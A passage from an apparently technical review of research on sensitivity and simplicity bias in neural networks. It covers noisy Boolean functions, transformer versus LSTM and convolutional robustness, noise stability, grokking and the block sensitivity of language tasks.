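Σ p^h(x,z) · (1 − p)^(n − h(x,z)) > ½,

where the sum runs over all strings x with f(x) = 1, and h(x,z) is the number of positions at which x and z differ. This is a vote among all the strings that could have produced z, with more weight for closer ones. A string whose answer differs from that of most of its neighbours tends to lose the vote. In the Fourier expansion, noise shrinks the high-degree terms the most, and those are the terms that make a function sensitive.

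For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues proved that the best predictor has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

| Flip rate | Normalised sensitivity of the best predictor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.24 |

They also checked every function of up to 4 bits and several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits, and never found a best predictor more sensitive than the true function. But exceptions exist, such as a weighted vote over six bits at a flip rate of 40%.

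Noise has to be fairly heavy before f stops being its own best predictor. If z matches x on all k relevant bits more than half the time, f is still the best predictor. This holds for flip rates up to about 13% when k = 5 and 9% when k = 7. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, proved that the share of functions that are their own best predictors changes abruptly once noise flips more than one bit per string on average. Above that level, the share shrinks doubly exponentially with the number of bits.

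Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are among the few functions that remain their own best predictors at every flip rate p below 50%. A noisy string has the correct parity if an even number of the k relevant bits flipped, which happens with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)^k), always more than half. Majority has this property because swapping all the ones and zeros reverses the answer, so a noisy string with more ones than zeros is at least as likely to come from a string with more ones as from one with more zeros.

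### Parities, majorities and random functions

Parity and odd majority are also the functions on which transformers did well. For each flip rate, Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with varied settings. On the three sparse majorities that both architectures had learned from clean data, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy and, even at modest noise, beat the best of the 300 LSTMs.

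For parity over 4 of 20 bits, they counted a run as a success if it scored at least 95% on clean strings. The two architectures had performed about equally well with clean training inputs, but only transformers succeeded with noisy ones. For parity, noise in the inputs is equivalent to wrong labels, because flipping an odd number of relevant bits reverses the correct label. A flip rate of 10% on 4 relevant bits is equivalent to 29.5% wrong labels, more than Bhattamishra and colleagues used on the same function.

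The transformers' advantage almost vanished on majority over 4 of 30 bits, where a tie counts as 1. None of the networks came close to learning this function. At a flip rate of 32%, the best predictor is the OR of the 4 bits, which outputs 1 unless all of them are 0. The OR has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true function, and is wrong on a quarter of clean strings.

To see which case is typical, the researchers generated 3,200 random functions of 10-bit strings, each depending on 5 to 7 of the bits, with flip rates from 0 to 30%. They trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy examples of each function. Because there are only about a thousand 10-bit strings, each appeared about five times on average, so a shortage of data was not the main obstacle. The transformers reached near-optimal accuracy on new noisy strings, with little overfitting. But they recovered the true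 function only when its sensitivity and its error on noisy strings were both close to the best predictor's. Accuracy on clean strings tended to fall as the sensitivity gap between the two functions grew.

These failures can occur without a bias towards simple functions, because any learner that minimises error on noisy strings will move towards the best predictor, whatever its own biases. Peters and colleagues recognise this problem. In their random functions, the gap in error grows with the gap in sensitivity.

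### The trap function

They therefore searched for a function whose best predictor is much less sensitive but barely more accurate. They chose one that depends on 8 of 14 bits and answers 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of the 8 are ones. At a flip rate of 20%, the best predictor also answers 1 when there are 2 ones, because the label is then 1 with a probability of 51.8%. The other differences between the two functions follow from their definitions:

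| | True function | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 when the number of ones is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |

Transformers trained on 10,000 noisy examples moved towards the best predictor, although a few runs ended up closer to the true function. LSTMs failed by memorising the training data.

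The researchers then changed what training minimises, from the prediction error alone to

prediction error − λ · (average sensitivity of the network's function),

with the sensitivity estimated at each training step. Because of the minus sign, a more sensitive function gets a lower total. Moving from the best predictor to the true function costs only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and adds almost 0.9 to the sensitivity, so a suitable reward can tip the balance. With λ = 1, most transformers moved much closer to the true function. The paper's abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalises low sensitivity, and only that version fits the argument.

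The method worked for only a narrow range of λ. If λ is too small, the best predictor still gets the best total, and if it is too large, functions even more sensitive than the true one do. Noisy validation data can't be used to choose λ, because the wrong function scores higher on them. The term also didn't help much on majority over 4 of 30 bits, where the best predictor is about 2 percentage points more accurate than the true function.

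The trap shows that a small change in the preference for sensitivity can decide between two nearly equal functions. It is weaker evidence that the transformers' own simplicity bias caused the original failure, because the best predictor was still slightly more accurate, so an unbiased learner would usually choose it too. The researchers evaluated each network at the point in training where it scored highest on noisy validation data, which also favours the best predictor. A better test would use one of the exceptional functions that are less sensitive than their best predictor. A low-sensitivity bias should help transformers learn such a function. Peters and colleagues give an example of one but report no training runs on it.

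### Feedforward networks and transformers on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with feedforward networks, also called multilayer perceptrons, on parities over half of the bits in a string. To add noise, Paren flipped one relevant bit in up to 40% of the examples. With a single parity, this is again equivalent to a wrong label, so the true function remains the best predictor. The experiments therefore test how well each architecture handles noise and difficulty, but not what it learns when noise makes a simpler, wrong function the best predictor.

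With clean data and 10,000 training steps, transformers and feedforward networks both reliably learned parity over 8 of 16 bits from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, feedforward networks could learn parity on strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformers' accuracy on 16-bit strings fell from 100% to 73.6%. When every batch was newly generated, transformers scored at chance on 12-bit strings.

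Paren also increased the number of steps in proportion to the dataset, so that each example appeared about 320 times. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on parity over 9 of 18 bits:

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Proportional steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
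| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |
| 240,000 | not tested | 100% / 100% |

With 10,000 steps, the transformers memorised the smallest dataset and could not fit the largest at all. When the number of steps was proportional to dataset size, more data helped. The two schedules are identical at 8,000 examples, so the 5-point difference in test accuracy there gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

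Paren concludes that transformers learn more slowly from more varied data, even when the number of training steps grows in proportion to the dataset. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000. This comparison is hard to interpret because a network can memorise a small dataset more easily. Test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%.

Variety also cannot explain the results on short strings. Only 4,096 strings of 12 bits exist, so a random dataset of 80,000 almost certainly contains all of them, and newly generated batches cannot add any others. Yet test accuracy was 97.5% with the fixed dataset and 49.9% with new batches. The accuracies differ because a fixed dataset contains some strings more often than others, and training repeats this imbalance on every pass. Across new batches, the imbalances average out.

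This fits the explanation Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) give for similar results in *Less Data, Faster Training*. Chance imbalances in a small dataset make some layers' weights grow faster, which speeds up learning in the others. A small dataset with random labels produced a comparable speed-up, so the benefit does not depend on information about the task. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the difference between small and large datasets. The effect also appeared in feedforward networks, which needed about 1,500 steps to learn parity over 6 of 20 bits with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all of the roughly one million strings. The contrast between Paren's architectures may therefore depend partly on how each was tuned.

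When Paren added noise, feedforward networks often fitted the wrong examples, while transformers were more likely to learn the parity. But transformers lost more accuracy than feedforward networks as the number of bits grew. Larger datasets increased both differences.

Another experiment trained transformers and feedforward networks on data with five short parities that each matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data but usually failed to use the reliable parity once it had 10 or more bits. Training on newly generated data instead of a fixed dataset improved the feedforward networks' results but often made the transformers' worse. The short parities acted as shortcuts, and transformers sometimes learned almost nothing when they had no fixed dataset to memorise.

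The two networks differed in size and training as well as architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate. Only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These two methods discourage memorisation, so they could account for some of the transformer's robustness to noise.

### Noise in real training data

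Peters and colleagues suggest that language models trained on text with errors may struggle to learn sensitive tasks such as arithmetic. Their transformers were tiny, with a median of about 32,500 parameters in the parity experiment. But the argument about the best predictor does not depend on size, so a larger network that fits noisy data better would get closer to the wrong function.

The argument depends on the amount of noise. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a calculation that depends on up to 68 tokens has all of them correct more than half the time, so in the Boolean setting the true function is the best predictor. The same holds if more than half of the training examples contain no errors, however corrupted the others are. Real errors also tend to cluster, and Peters and colleagues point out that correlated flips can make the best predictor more sensitive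 than the true function.

Text also differs from random bits in that corruption is often visible. A flipped bit leaves no trace, because every string of bits is a valid input. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 on data that included up to 20% random tokens. At 20%, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. They explain this by assuming that gibberish and real text never overlap, so a model can learn to treat them separately.

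Noise can still do harm for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that random tokens can make training break down in models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, replaced 15% of a 1-billion-parameter model's training sequences with random tokens. The model became worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, rose from 114 to 160. A short warm-up on sequences generated by random recurrent networks reduced this to 94, so a model's starting point can matter as much as the noise.

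Instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses, offers a closer parallel to noisy inputs with correct labels. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that training on deliberately garbled instructions may make models more robust to garbled requests. This robustness is a different goal from learning the exact rule for clean inputs.

The same distinction matters for error-correcting codes, which Peters and colleagues name as a task ill-suited to transformers. A decoder infers the original information from noisy measurements, and its inputs are as noisy in use as in training, so the network should learn the best predictor on noisy inputs. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that decodes two kinds of quantum code with near-optimal error rates under realistic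 noise.

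## Low sensitivity in image and text models, and its link to robustness and flat minima

Because images and sentences have no bits to flip, *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests for a low-sensitivity bias by adding random noise to one word or one small patch of an image and checking whether the prediction changes. By this measure, the transformers tested were less sensitive than feedforward networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs. The evidence is stronger for images than for text, where it conflicts with the results of Bhattamishra and colleagues on film reviews.

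### Adding noise to one token

Suppose a network classifies inputs X made of T tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues define its sensitivity as

S = (1/T) Σ P(the prediction for X differs from the prediction for X with token i changed),

where the sum runs over the T positions. If the tokens are bits and the change is a flip, S is the normalised sensitivity.

They add Gaussian noise to each token and control the size of the change through the noise's variance. They had considered replacing each token with a random one, but a random patch or word can be very different from the original, whereas flipping one bit changes a string as little as possible.

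A vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a token, so a 32×32 image cut into patches of 4×4 pixels gives 64 tokens. The researchers added noise to each patch in turn, five times per patch, using about 30% of the training images. They didn't use test images because sensitivity on them would partly reflect how well each network generalises.

For text, they applied layer normalisation to the vectors that represent words or parts of words, which gives the entries of each vector a variance of about 1, and then added the noise. The noise in the main text experiments has a variance of 15, so it is nearly four times as large as a typical entry, and the noisy vector's correlation with the original is only about 0.25. This is closer to replacing the word than to changing it slightly. A repeat with a variance of 4 ranked the networks in the same order, but that noise is still twice as large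 as a typical entry.

### Low sensitivity or few tokens?

A function that depends on only a few bits has low average sensitivity, so Boolean experiments often cannot distinguish a preference for insensitive functions from a preference for functions of few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues built a dataset in which the two preferences can conflict. Each sequence has 50 tokens and one of two labels. It contains one or more copies of a marker token that always matches the label, and several common tokens, most of which match it. The remaining tokens in the sequence are irrelevant. A film review is similar if it contains one decisive word and many mildly positive or negative ones.

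A network can get every label right by looking for the marker or by taking a majority vote of the common tokens. The researchers varied the numbers of tokens to change which rule was less sensitive:

| | Three markers | One marker |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokens for and against the label | 3 and 2 | 12 and 5 |
| Sensitivity of the marker rule | 0 | 0.034 |
| Sensitivity of the majority vote | 0.288 | 0 |
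| Rule that the transformer learned | marker | majority vote |

When a sequence has three markers and its common tokens split 3–2, the marker rule is less sensitive than the majority vote, because changing one marker leaves two others while changing one common token can reverse the vote. With one marker and a 12–5 vote, the marker rule is more sensitive. To see which rule a one-layer transformer had learned, the researchers tested it on sequences with the wrong markers. Accuracy fell to 0 in the three-marker setting, where the model followed the markers, but stayed high in the one-marker setting, where it mostly followed the vote. Four other settings gave similar results.

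The transformer therefore does not always prefer to use few tokens. However, the less sensitive rule also has the stronger signal, which could explain the results without any preference for low sensitivity. A classifier with no attention, which simply adds up a weight for each token, would respond to the wrong markers in the same way as the transformer. After one gradient step from zero, the markers in this classifier contribute about 140 times as much as the common tokens in the three-marker setting, and about 0.4 times as much in the one-marker setting.

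### Comparisons with other architectures

The main experiments compare networks trained on standard datasets. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. ConvMixer cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with convolutions instead of attention. The noise level differs between datasets, so the values are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset and task | Transformers | Other networks |
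|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: photographs in 10 classes | 0.0014, 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing | 0.0098 | convolutional 0.045, feedforward 0.051 and 0.056 |
| SVHN: house numbers | 0.015 | ResNet-18 0.052 |
| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
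| QQP: are two questions paraphrases? | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

On each image dataset, the networks reached similar training accuracy. ConvMixer is the most useful comparison because it also cuts images into patches but has high sensitivity, so patches do not explain the transformers' low sensitivity. ConvMixer also makes learning rate a less likely explanation. Large steps can steer training towards flatter solutions, and on CIFAR-10 one transformer's learning rate was 100 times ResNet-18's. ConvMixer's learning rate was much closer to that transformer's, yet it was as sensitive as ResNet-18.

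The transformers' low sensitivity on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on their depth or number of attention heads. Vasudeva and colleagues used SGD for the main image experiments, and a transformer trained with Adam was only slightly more sensitive. On ImageNet, they compared large pretrained networks, whose sensitivity differed by less than a factor of two. Those networks also differ greatly in size, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of architecture.

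The researchers trained four-layer text networks from scratch. The transformer was RoBERTa, in which every position can attend to every other. Accuracy matters because a network that gives almost every pair the same answer also has a sensitivity near 0. MRPC has only 4,076 training pairs, so the transformer's sensitivity of 0.002 would mean little if it had mainly learned to give the more common answer.

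LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens they read. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, except at the special first token that it uses for classification. A version of RoBERTa that replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, was even less sensitive. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that softmax raises sensitivity by concentrating attention on fewer tokens, so that each of them matters more.

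They also tested GPT-2, which uses causal masking like most current language models. It was more sensitive than RoBERTa, though still much less sensitive than the LSTM. Like the LSTM, it was more sensitive to recent tokens, so part of RoBERTa's advantage may come from attending in both directions.

The size of the gap depends on where the noise is added. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as the transformer to noise in a single patch, but only about twice as sensitive to weaker noise across the whole image. On QQP, the LSTM was 3 times as sensitive as RoBERTa to noise in one token and 2.2 times as sensitive to noise in all of them. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer the single-token measure because it separates the architectures more clearly, but that does not make it a better measure of simplicity. Transformers may be especially good at tolerating noise in a single patch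 because attention can average that patch with clean ones.

Theory does not yet explain why transformers are less sensitive than feedforward networks. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that extremely wide transformers with simplified attention learn low-degree terms at least as fast as higher-degree ones, as long as both degrees are even or both are odd. Feedforward networks have the same property, so this result cannot explain the difference.

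### Robustness to corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C is a test set of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, or digital distortions such as changes in contrast. Two vision transformers were more accurate than two convolutional networks on almost all of the 14 types of corruption, including several weather and digital effects, which do not resemble the noise used to measure sensitivity. This is a correlation between low sensitivity and robustness across four networks that also differ in many other ways.

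The researchers then intervened by training the transformer to be less sensitive. One method added noisy copies of the images to the training set with their original labels. The other added a penalty to the loss:

loss + 0.25 · (output for X − output for X with one noisy patch)².

Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, particularly those with noise or blur.

*Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes this experiment as a way to establish a "causal" link between low sensitivity and robustness. The 2025 version calls the link "concrete", which is more cautious and fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that this kind of training makes a transformer more robust, but both methods also expose the network to noise, and the researchers used higher learning rates with them than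 in normal training. Either difference could improve robustness even if average sensitivity has no effect. The experiment also doesn't show that low sensitivity explains why transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. A more direct test would lower a convolutional network's sensitivity to the transformer's level and see whether the difference in robustness disappears.

Vasudeva and colleagues also proved a bound for Boolean functions. Suppose each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one. If no string has sensitivity above s, the output changes with probability at most

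½(1 − ρ^(s²)).

For ρ = 0.9 and s = 4, the bound is 41%, but parity over 4 bits changes 17% of the time, so the bound can be far from the true value.

Lower sensitivity is not always better. Peters and colleagues had to reward higher sensitivity to recover the true function from noisy inputs. In CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, the correct label is still recognisable after corruption, so a model should ignore the corruption.

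### Flat minima

In a linear model, a change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. If the output is θ · x, changing x by Δx changes the output by θ · Δx. Changing the weights θ by

Δθ = (θ · Δx / ‖x‖²) x

has exactly the same effect. A linear model that resists small input changes therefore also resists the matching weight changes. Deep networks have no such exact equivalence, although the theorem of Hahn and Rofin links high sensitivity to sharpness in transformers on long bit strings.

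Vasudeva and colleagues tested the link on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of a trained vision transformer:

| Training | Average change in output | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.2 | 53% |
| With sensitivity penalty | 9.0 | 40% |

This is an intervention, but the transformer with the penalty also had a learning rate of 0.16 instead of 0.1, which may itself have favoured a flatter minimum. The 77% fall in the average output change probably exaggerates the effect. The penalty compares raw outputs, so a network can reduce the penalty by making all its outputs smaller, which would also reduce the average change under weight noise. The share of predictions that changed, which does not depend on the overall scale of the outputs, fell by only about a quarter.

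The experiment did not measure sharpness in convolutional networks, so it does not show that transformers find flatter minima than convolutional networks do. Vasudeva and colleagues also point out that flat minima do not always generalise better.

### Grokking

Vasudeva and colleagues also tracked sensitivity during grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and measured sensitivity by adding a little noise to the vectors that represent the numbers.

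| Epochs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | rises to 100% | rises slightly | falls sharply |
| 500–3,000 | 100% | low | rises |
| 3,000–9,800 | 100% | low | falls steadily |
| After 9,800 | 100% | high | rises, then falls |

Between epochs 3,000 and 9,800, accuracy and the overall size of the weights barely changed, but sensitivity kept falling, so it reflected progress that did not show up in the usual measures. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that the later rise occurs because the network's first general solution is fragile and further training makes it more robust.

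When two-layer transformers were trained on the parity of 4 bits out of 40, sensitivity instead increased while accuracy was still near 50%. It then settled at 0.1, the normalised sensitivity of the correct function. This happened in all six training setups.

These results are correlations, since the researchers measured sensitivity without changing it. Sensitivity is also hard to use as a warning sign, because it can rise or fall as a network makes progress. A rise does not guarantee that the network is learning a general rule, since Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks also became more sensitive while memorising random labels. For sparse parity, the measurement can be compared with the target value of 0.1, but on most real tasks nobody knows the correct function's sensitivity.

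### The conflict over text

Bhattamishra and colleagues found no sensitivity gap between transformers and LSTMs on the film reviews, but Vasudeva and colleagues found a large one on paraphrase tasks. Both groups found low sensitivity in transformers on Boolean data, so their results on text probably differ because of how they handled text.

Vasudeva and colleagues point to how sensitivity was measured as an explanation, because the earlier experiments replaced whole words. They also cite a result by Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli that random attention layers tend to be more sensitive to word changes than fully connected layers. The type of change matters, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried adding noise to word vectors on one of their two datasets, and in the 2024 version of their paper, Vasudeva and colleagues describe their own noise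 level as consistent with the one Bhattamishra and colleagues used. Adding noise with a variance of 15 is also not very different from replacing a word.

The scale of the word vectors could also affect the ranking, because the same noise disturbs a network less if its vectors are larger. Vasudeva and colleagues avoided this problem by normalising the vectors first.

The tasks also differ. A few words often determine a review's sentiment, but recognising a paraphrase requires comparing two texts. An LSTM must retain information from the first sentence while reading the second, so noise near the end could disrupt its memory just before it answers. This could explain the LSTMs' greater sensitivity to late tokens, but neither group tested it.

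Finally, if the transformers learned the paraphrase tasks less well than the LSTMs, they could have low sensitivity simply because they rarely changed their answer. An experiment that trained the same networks on both kinds of task, matched their accuracy and applied both measures would show which of these differences matters. Without such an experiment, the evidence for a general sensitivity gap between transformers and LSTMs on text is weak.

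### Noise stability as an alternative

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure for real-valued inputs and language models. A bit can only be flipped, but a word vector can change in any direction and by any amount, so the measured sensitivity depends on an arbitrary choice of noise. Geometric influence avoids this choice by using derivatives. It averages |∂f/∂xᵢ| over inputs and sums over all coordinates i.

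They used this measure to find that a few tokens carry most of the influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. By their calculation, Friedgut's theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens with at least a tenth of the total influence each, compared with the 5 to 10 they observed. This comparison is misleading because at most ten tokens can each carry a tenth of the total. The influence is still concentrated, since five such tokens account for at least half of it.

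The first and last tokens had the most influence, although every token had some. Vasudeva and colleagues found that RoBERTa's sensitivity was much more even. However, they counted changed predictions in small classifiers trained from scratch, while Haris and colleagues measured derivatives in models already trained on large amounts of text.

For real-valued inputs, noise stability uses Gaussian noise instead of random bit flips. Let X be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let Z be another, independent of X. The noisy input is

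Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. When ρ is close to 1, Y is almost the same as X, and when ρ is 0, they are unrelated. The noise stability of a function f is

Stab(f, ρ) = E[f(X) · f(Y)] = Σ ρ^|α| · c(α)².

The sum is the Gaussian version of the Fourier expansion. Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs, replace the parities. Each c(α) is the coefficient of a Hermite polynomial of degree |α|. Noise therefore shrinks high-degree terms the most, as it does for bits.

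For Boolean functions, average sensitivity is the slope of the noise stability curve at ρ = 1, so it measures the effect of very slight noise. Lower values of ρ correspond to heavier noise. For example, the noise stability of parity over k bits is ρ^k.

Noise stability also limits how much of a function's weight can be at high degree. If noise reduces E[f(X)²] by a fraction δ, the share of the weight at degree D or above is at most

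δ / (1 − ρ^D).

The corresponding limit from average sensitivity is as(f)/D. At degree 15, Haris and colleagues' estimates of the limit were smaller with noise stability than with average sensitivity for all four models they tested, by a factor of 2 for BERT and about 10 for RoBERTa. However, the calculation assumes Gaussian inputs, and real word vectors may not follow that distribution.

They also calculated how noise passes through a single attention layer with very wide vectors. If K and Q are random matrices, each position attends almost entirely to one other position. The output's stability is then proportional to ρ · s(ρ), where s(ρ) is the probability that the noise doesn't change which position receives that attention. The result is harder to extend to deep networks. A simple layer-by-layer approximation predicted that stability would level off above zero, but in simulated transformers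 whose layers shrank their inputs, stability fell to zero.

### Training for noise stability

Haris and colleagues also turned noise stability into a training method. They make a noisy copy Y of each input X by keeping each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replacing it with a random one. If pᵢ(X) is the probability the network gives to answer i, training minimises

loss − γ Σ pᵢ(X) · pᵢ(Y),

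where γ sets the strength of the extra term. The term rewards the network for giving the same answer to both inputs.

| Task | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | generalised after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500 |
| Parity of 2 or 3 bits with wrong labels | about 35% faster |
| Predicting the next token of Wikipedia text | reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000 |

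These experiments were interventions, unlike the measurements of sensitivity during grokking, but they were tiny. The text model had four layers of width 30 and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it was trained on 1,000 examples. Haris and colleagues also tried many values of ρ and γ on the text task, which gave the new method more chances to do well than ordinary training had.

It is not clear why the method works. In modular addition, changing either number almost always changes the answer, so the correct function is not stable under this noise. In sparse parity without the extra term, the network's stability starts high and must fall towards ρ^k as it learns. The fall begins before accuracy improves, much as Vasudeva and colleagues saw sensitivity rise early on the same kind of task. The extra term therefore rewards the network for staying more stable than the function it has to learn, yet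 it speeds up learning, which Haris and colleagues describe as unexpected. The term is largest when the network is confident about both inputs, so it may help by rewarding confidence instead of simplicity.

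## How sensitive real language tasks are

A bias towards insensitive functions helps only if the tasks are insensitive. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimated the sensitivity of common language tasks. Judging whether a review is positive had low sensitivity, while tasks that require reasoning about two sentences were often much more sensitive. Sensitivity predicted which tasks were hard for simple classifiers and LSTMs, but not for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a large body of text.

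### Counting groups of words

Flipping a bit always gives another valid string, but replacing a word at random often gives nonsense. Single words can also be too small a unit for measuring sensitivity. In the invented review "A warm, funny and clever film", plausible replacements for "funny" are nearly all compliments, because the other adjectives are positive. Replacing all three adjectives together can easily make the review negative.

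Block sensitivity allows for both problems. Roughly, it is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of words that can each change the label. To define it exactly, let f(x) be the label of a text x, on a scale from −1 to +1. The sensitivity of a group of positions P is

s(f, x, P) = variance of f(X),

where X is a random text that matches x everywhere outside P, with natural-sounding texts more likely. The block sensitivity at x is

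bs(f, x) = max Σ s(f, x, Pᵢ),

where the maximum is over all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping groups. For random bits, a group of one bit scores 1 if flipping it changes the output, so parity has a block sensitivity of n.

In the invented review, the three adjectives score almost nothing as separate groups but up to 1 as a single group, so the block sensitivity is about 1. Now suppose the task is to decide whether "Maria sold her car to Tom on Friday" implies "Tom bought a car". The first sentence no longer implies the second if we change "sold" to "showed", "car" to "boat" or "Tom" to "Ann" in the first, or "Tom" to "Ann", "bought" to "stole" or "car" to "house" in the second. That makes six groups, so the block sensitivity could be as high as 6.

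Because the measure uses variance, a word can count for little even when almost any replacement would flip the label. If a share q of the replacements gives the opposite label, the group scores 4q(1 − q). The score is 1 when half of them flip the label, but only 0.36 when nine in ten do, the same as when one in ten does.

Hahn and colleagues proved that simple classifiers cannot have high block sensitivity if they score every run of k words, average the scores and apply a smooth function to the average. If no score exceeds C in absolute value and the smooth function magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k², however long the text is. Replacing a group P of the n words changes at most k|P| scores, which moves the average by at most 2Ck|P|/n. The variance depends on the square of this amount, and the squared group sizes add up to at most n², so n cancels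 out.

The bound applies to a classifier's continuous score, not to a yes-or-no answer. The majority function also averages its input bits, but it then applies a hard threshold, so its sensitivity on a balanced 100-bit string is 50.

### Estimating sensitivity with two models

Estimating block sensitivity requires plausible replacements for groups of words and correct labels for the resulting texts. Hahn and colleagues used the language model XLNet to generate 10 replacements for each group. In most tasks, they labelled the new texts with a version of RoBERTa trained on the task. The variance of the outputs was the group's score, and the block sensitivity estimate was the highest total score for any set of non-overlapping groups.

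A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible groups of words, so the search covered only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of larger chunks. The sensitivity estimates are therefore lower bounds. On 20 short reviews, a full search raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59 but left the ranking of the reviews almost unchanged.

They examined at least 150 examples for most tasks. Many of the tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

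| Task | Estimated block sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film and customer reviews, subjectivity, polarity of opinions | low, mostly below 3 |
| GLUE: film reviews (SST-2), sentence similarity (STS-B), duplicate questions (QQP) | similar to the first row |
| GLUE: inference (MNLI), matching questions to answers (QNLI), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | substantially higher |
| Inference (RTE), paraphrase (MRPC), what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | highest |
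| A word's part of speech or grammatical relation | low |
| Distance to the word it depends on | higher |
| Choosing "himself" or "themselves" | slightly above the first row |

Simple text classification is far from parity. If the sentiment of a 20-word review behaved like parity, its block sensitivity would be 20, but most estimates for simple text classification were below 3. These estimates also levelled off as texts got longer, while the estimates for GLUE and parsing kept rising.

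Vasudeva and colleagues' transformer hardly ever changed its answer on MRPC. Since MRPC is a highly sensitive task, this is a further reason to suspect that the transformer had learned it poorly. The two measures of sensitivity differ, but a network that had learned such a sensitive task well should probably change its answer more often.

### Predicting errors

Hahn and colleagues compared each task's sensitivity with the share of errors that a classifier avoided, relative to always giving the most common label. The table shows the correlations across tasks, with replacements from XLNet and from a second language model, u-PMLM:

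| Classifier | XLNet | u-PMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Sensitivity, as estimated with XLNet, accounted for about half of the variation between tasks for the word-averaging classifier and two-thirds for the LSTM. Label balance predicted little for either model.

In a separate experiment, Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on random functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits. The LSTMs fitted insensitive functions quickly but did little better than chance on highly sensitive ones, even after 100,000 steps. This need not conflict with LSTMs' success on 40-bit parity, because these functions were random mixtures of many parities and lacked the simple two-state solution that parity has.

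Within SST-2, all three classifiers made more errors on sensitive reviews. In a logistic regression of accuracy on sensitivity, the slopes were −1.22 for word averaging, −1.16 for the LSTM and −1.37 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was more accurate than the other two on sensitive reviews, but its accuracy fell just as steeply as sensitivity increased. Part of its slope may be circular, because RoBERTa also supplied the labels used to estimate sensitivity. If its prediction for a review is uncertain, its labels for similar reviews may vary more, which would raise the sensitivity estimate, and the prediction is also more likely to be wrong.

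The sensitive reviews tended to mix praise and criticism. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had a sensitivity of 1.88, while "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" had 0.93. Length had no effect on sensitivity once this mixture was accounted for.

### How far the estimates depend on the models

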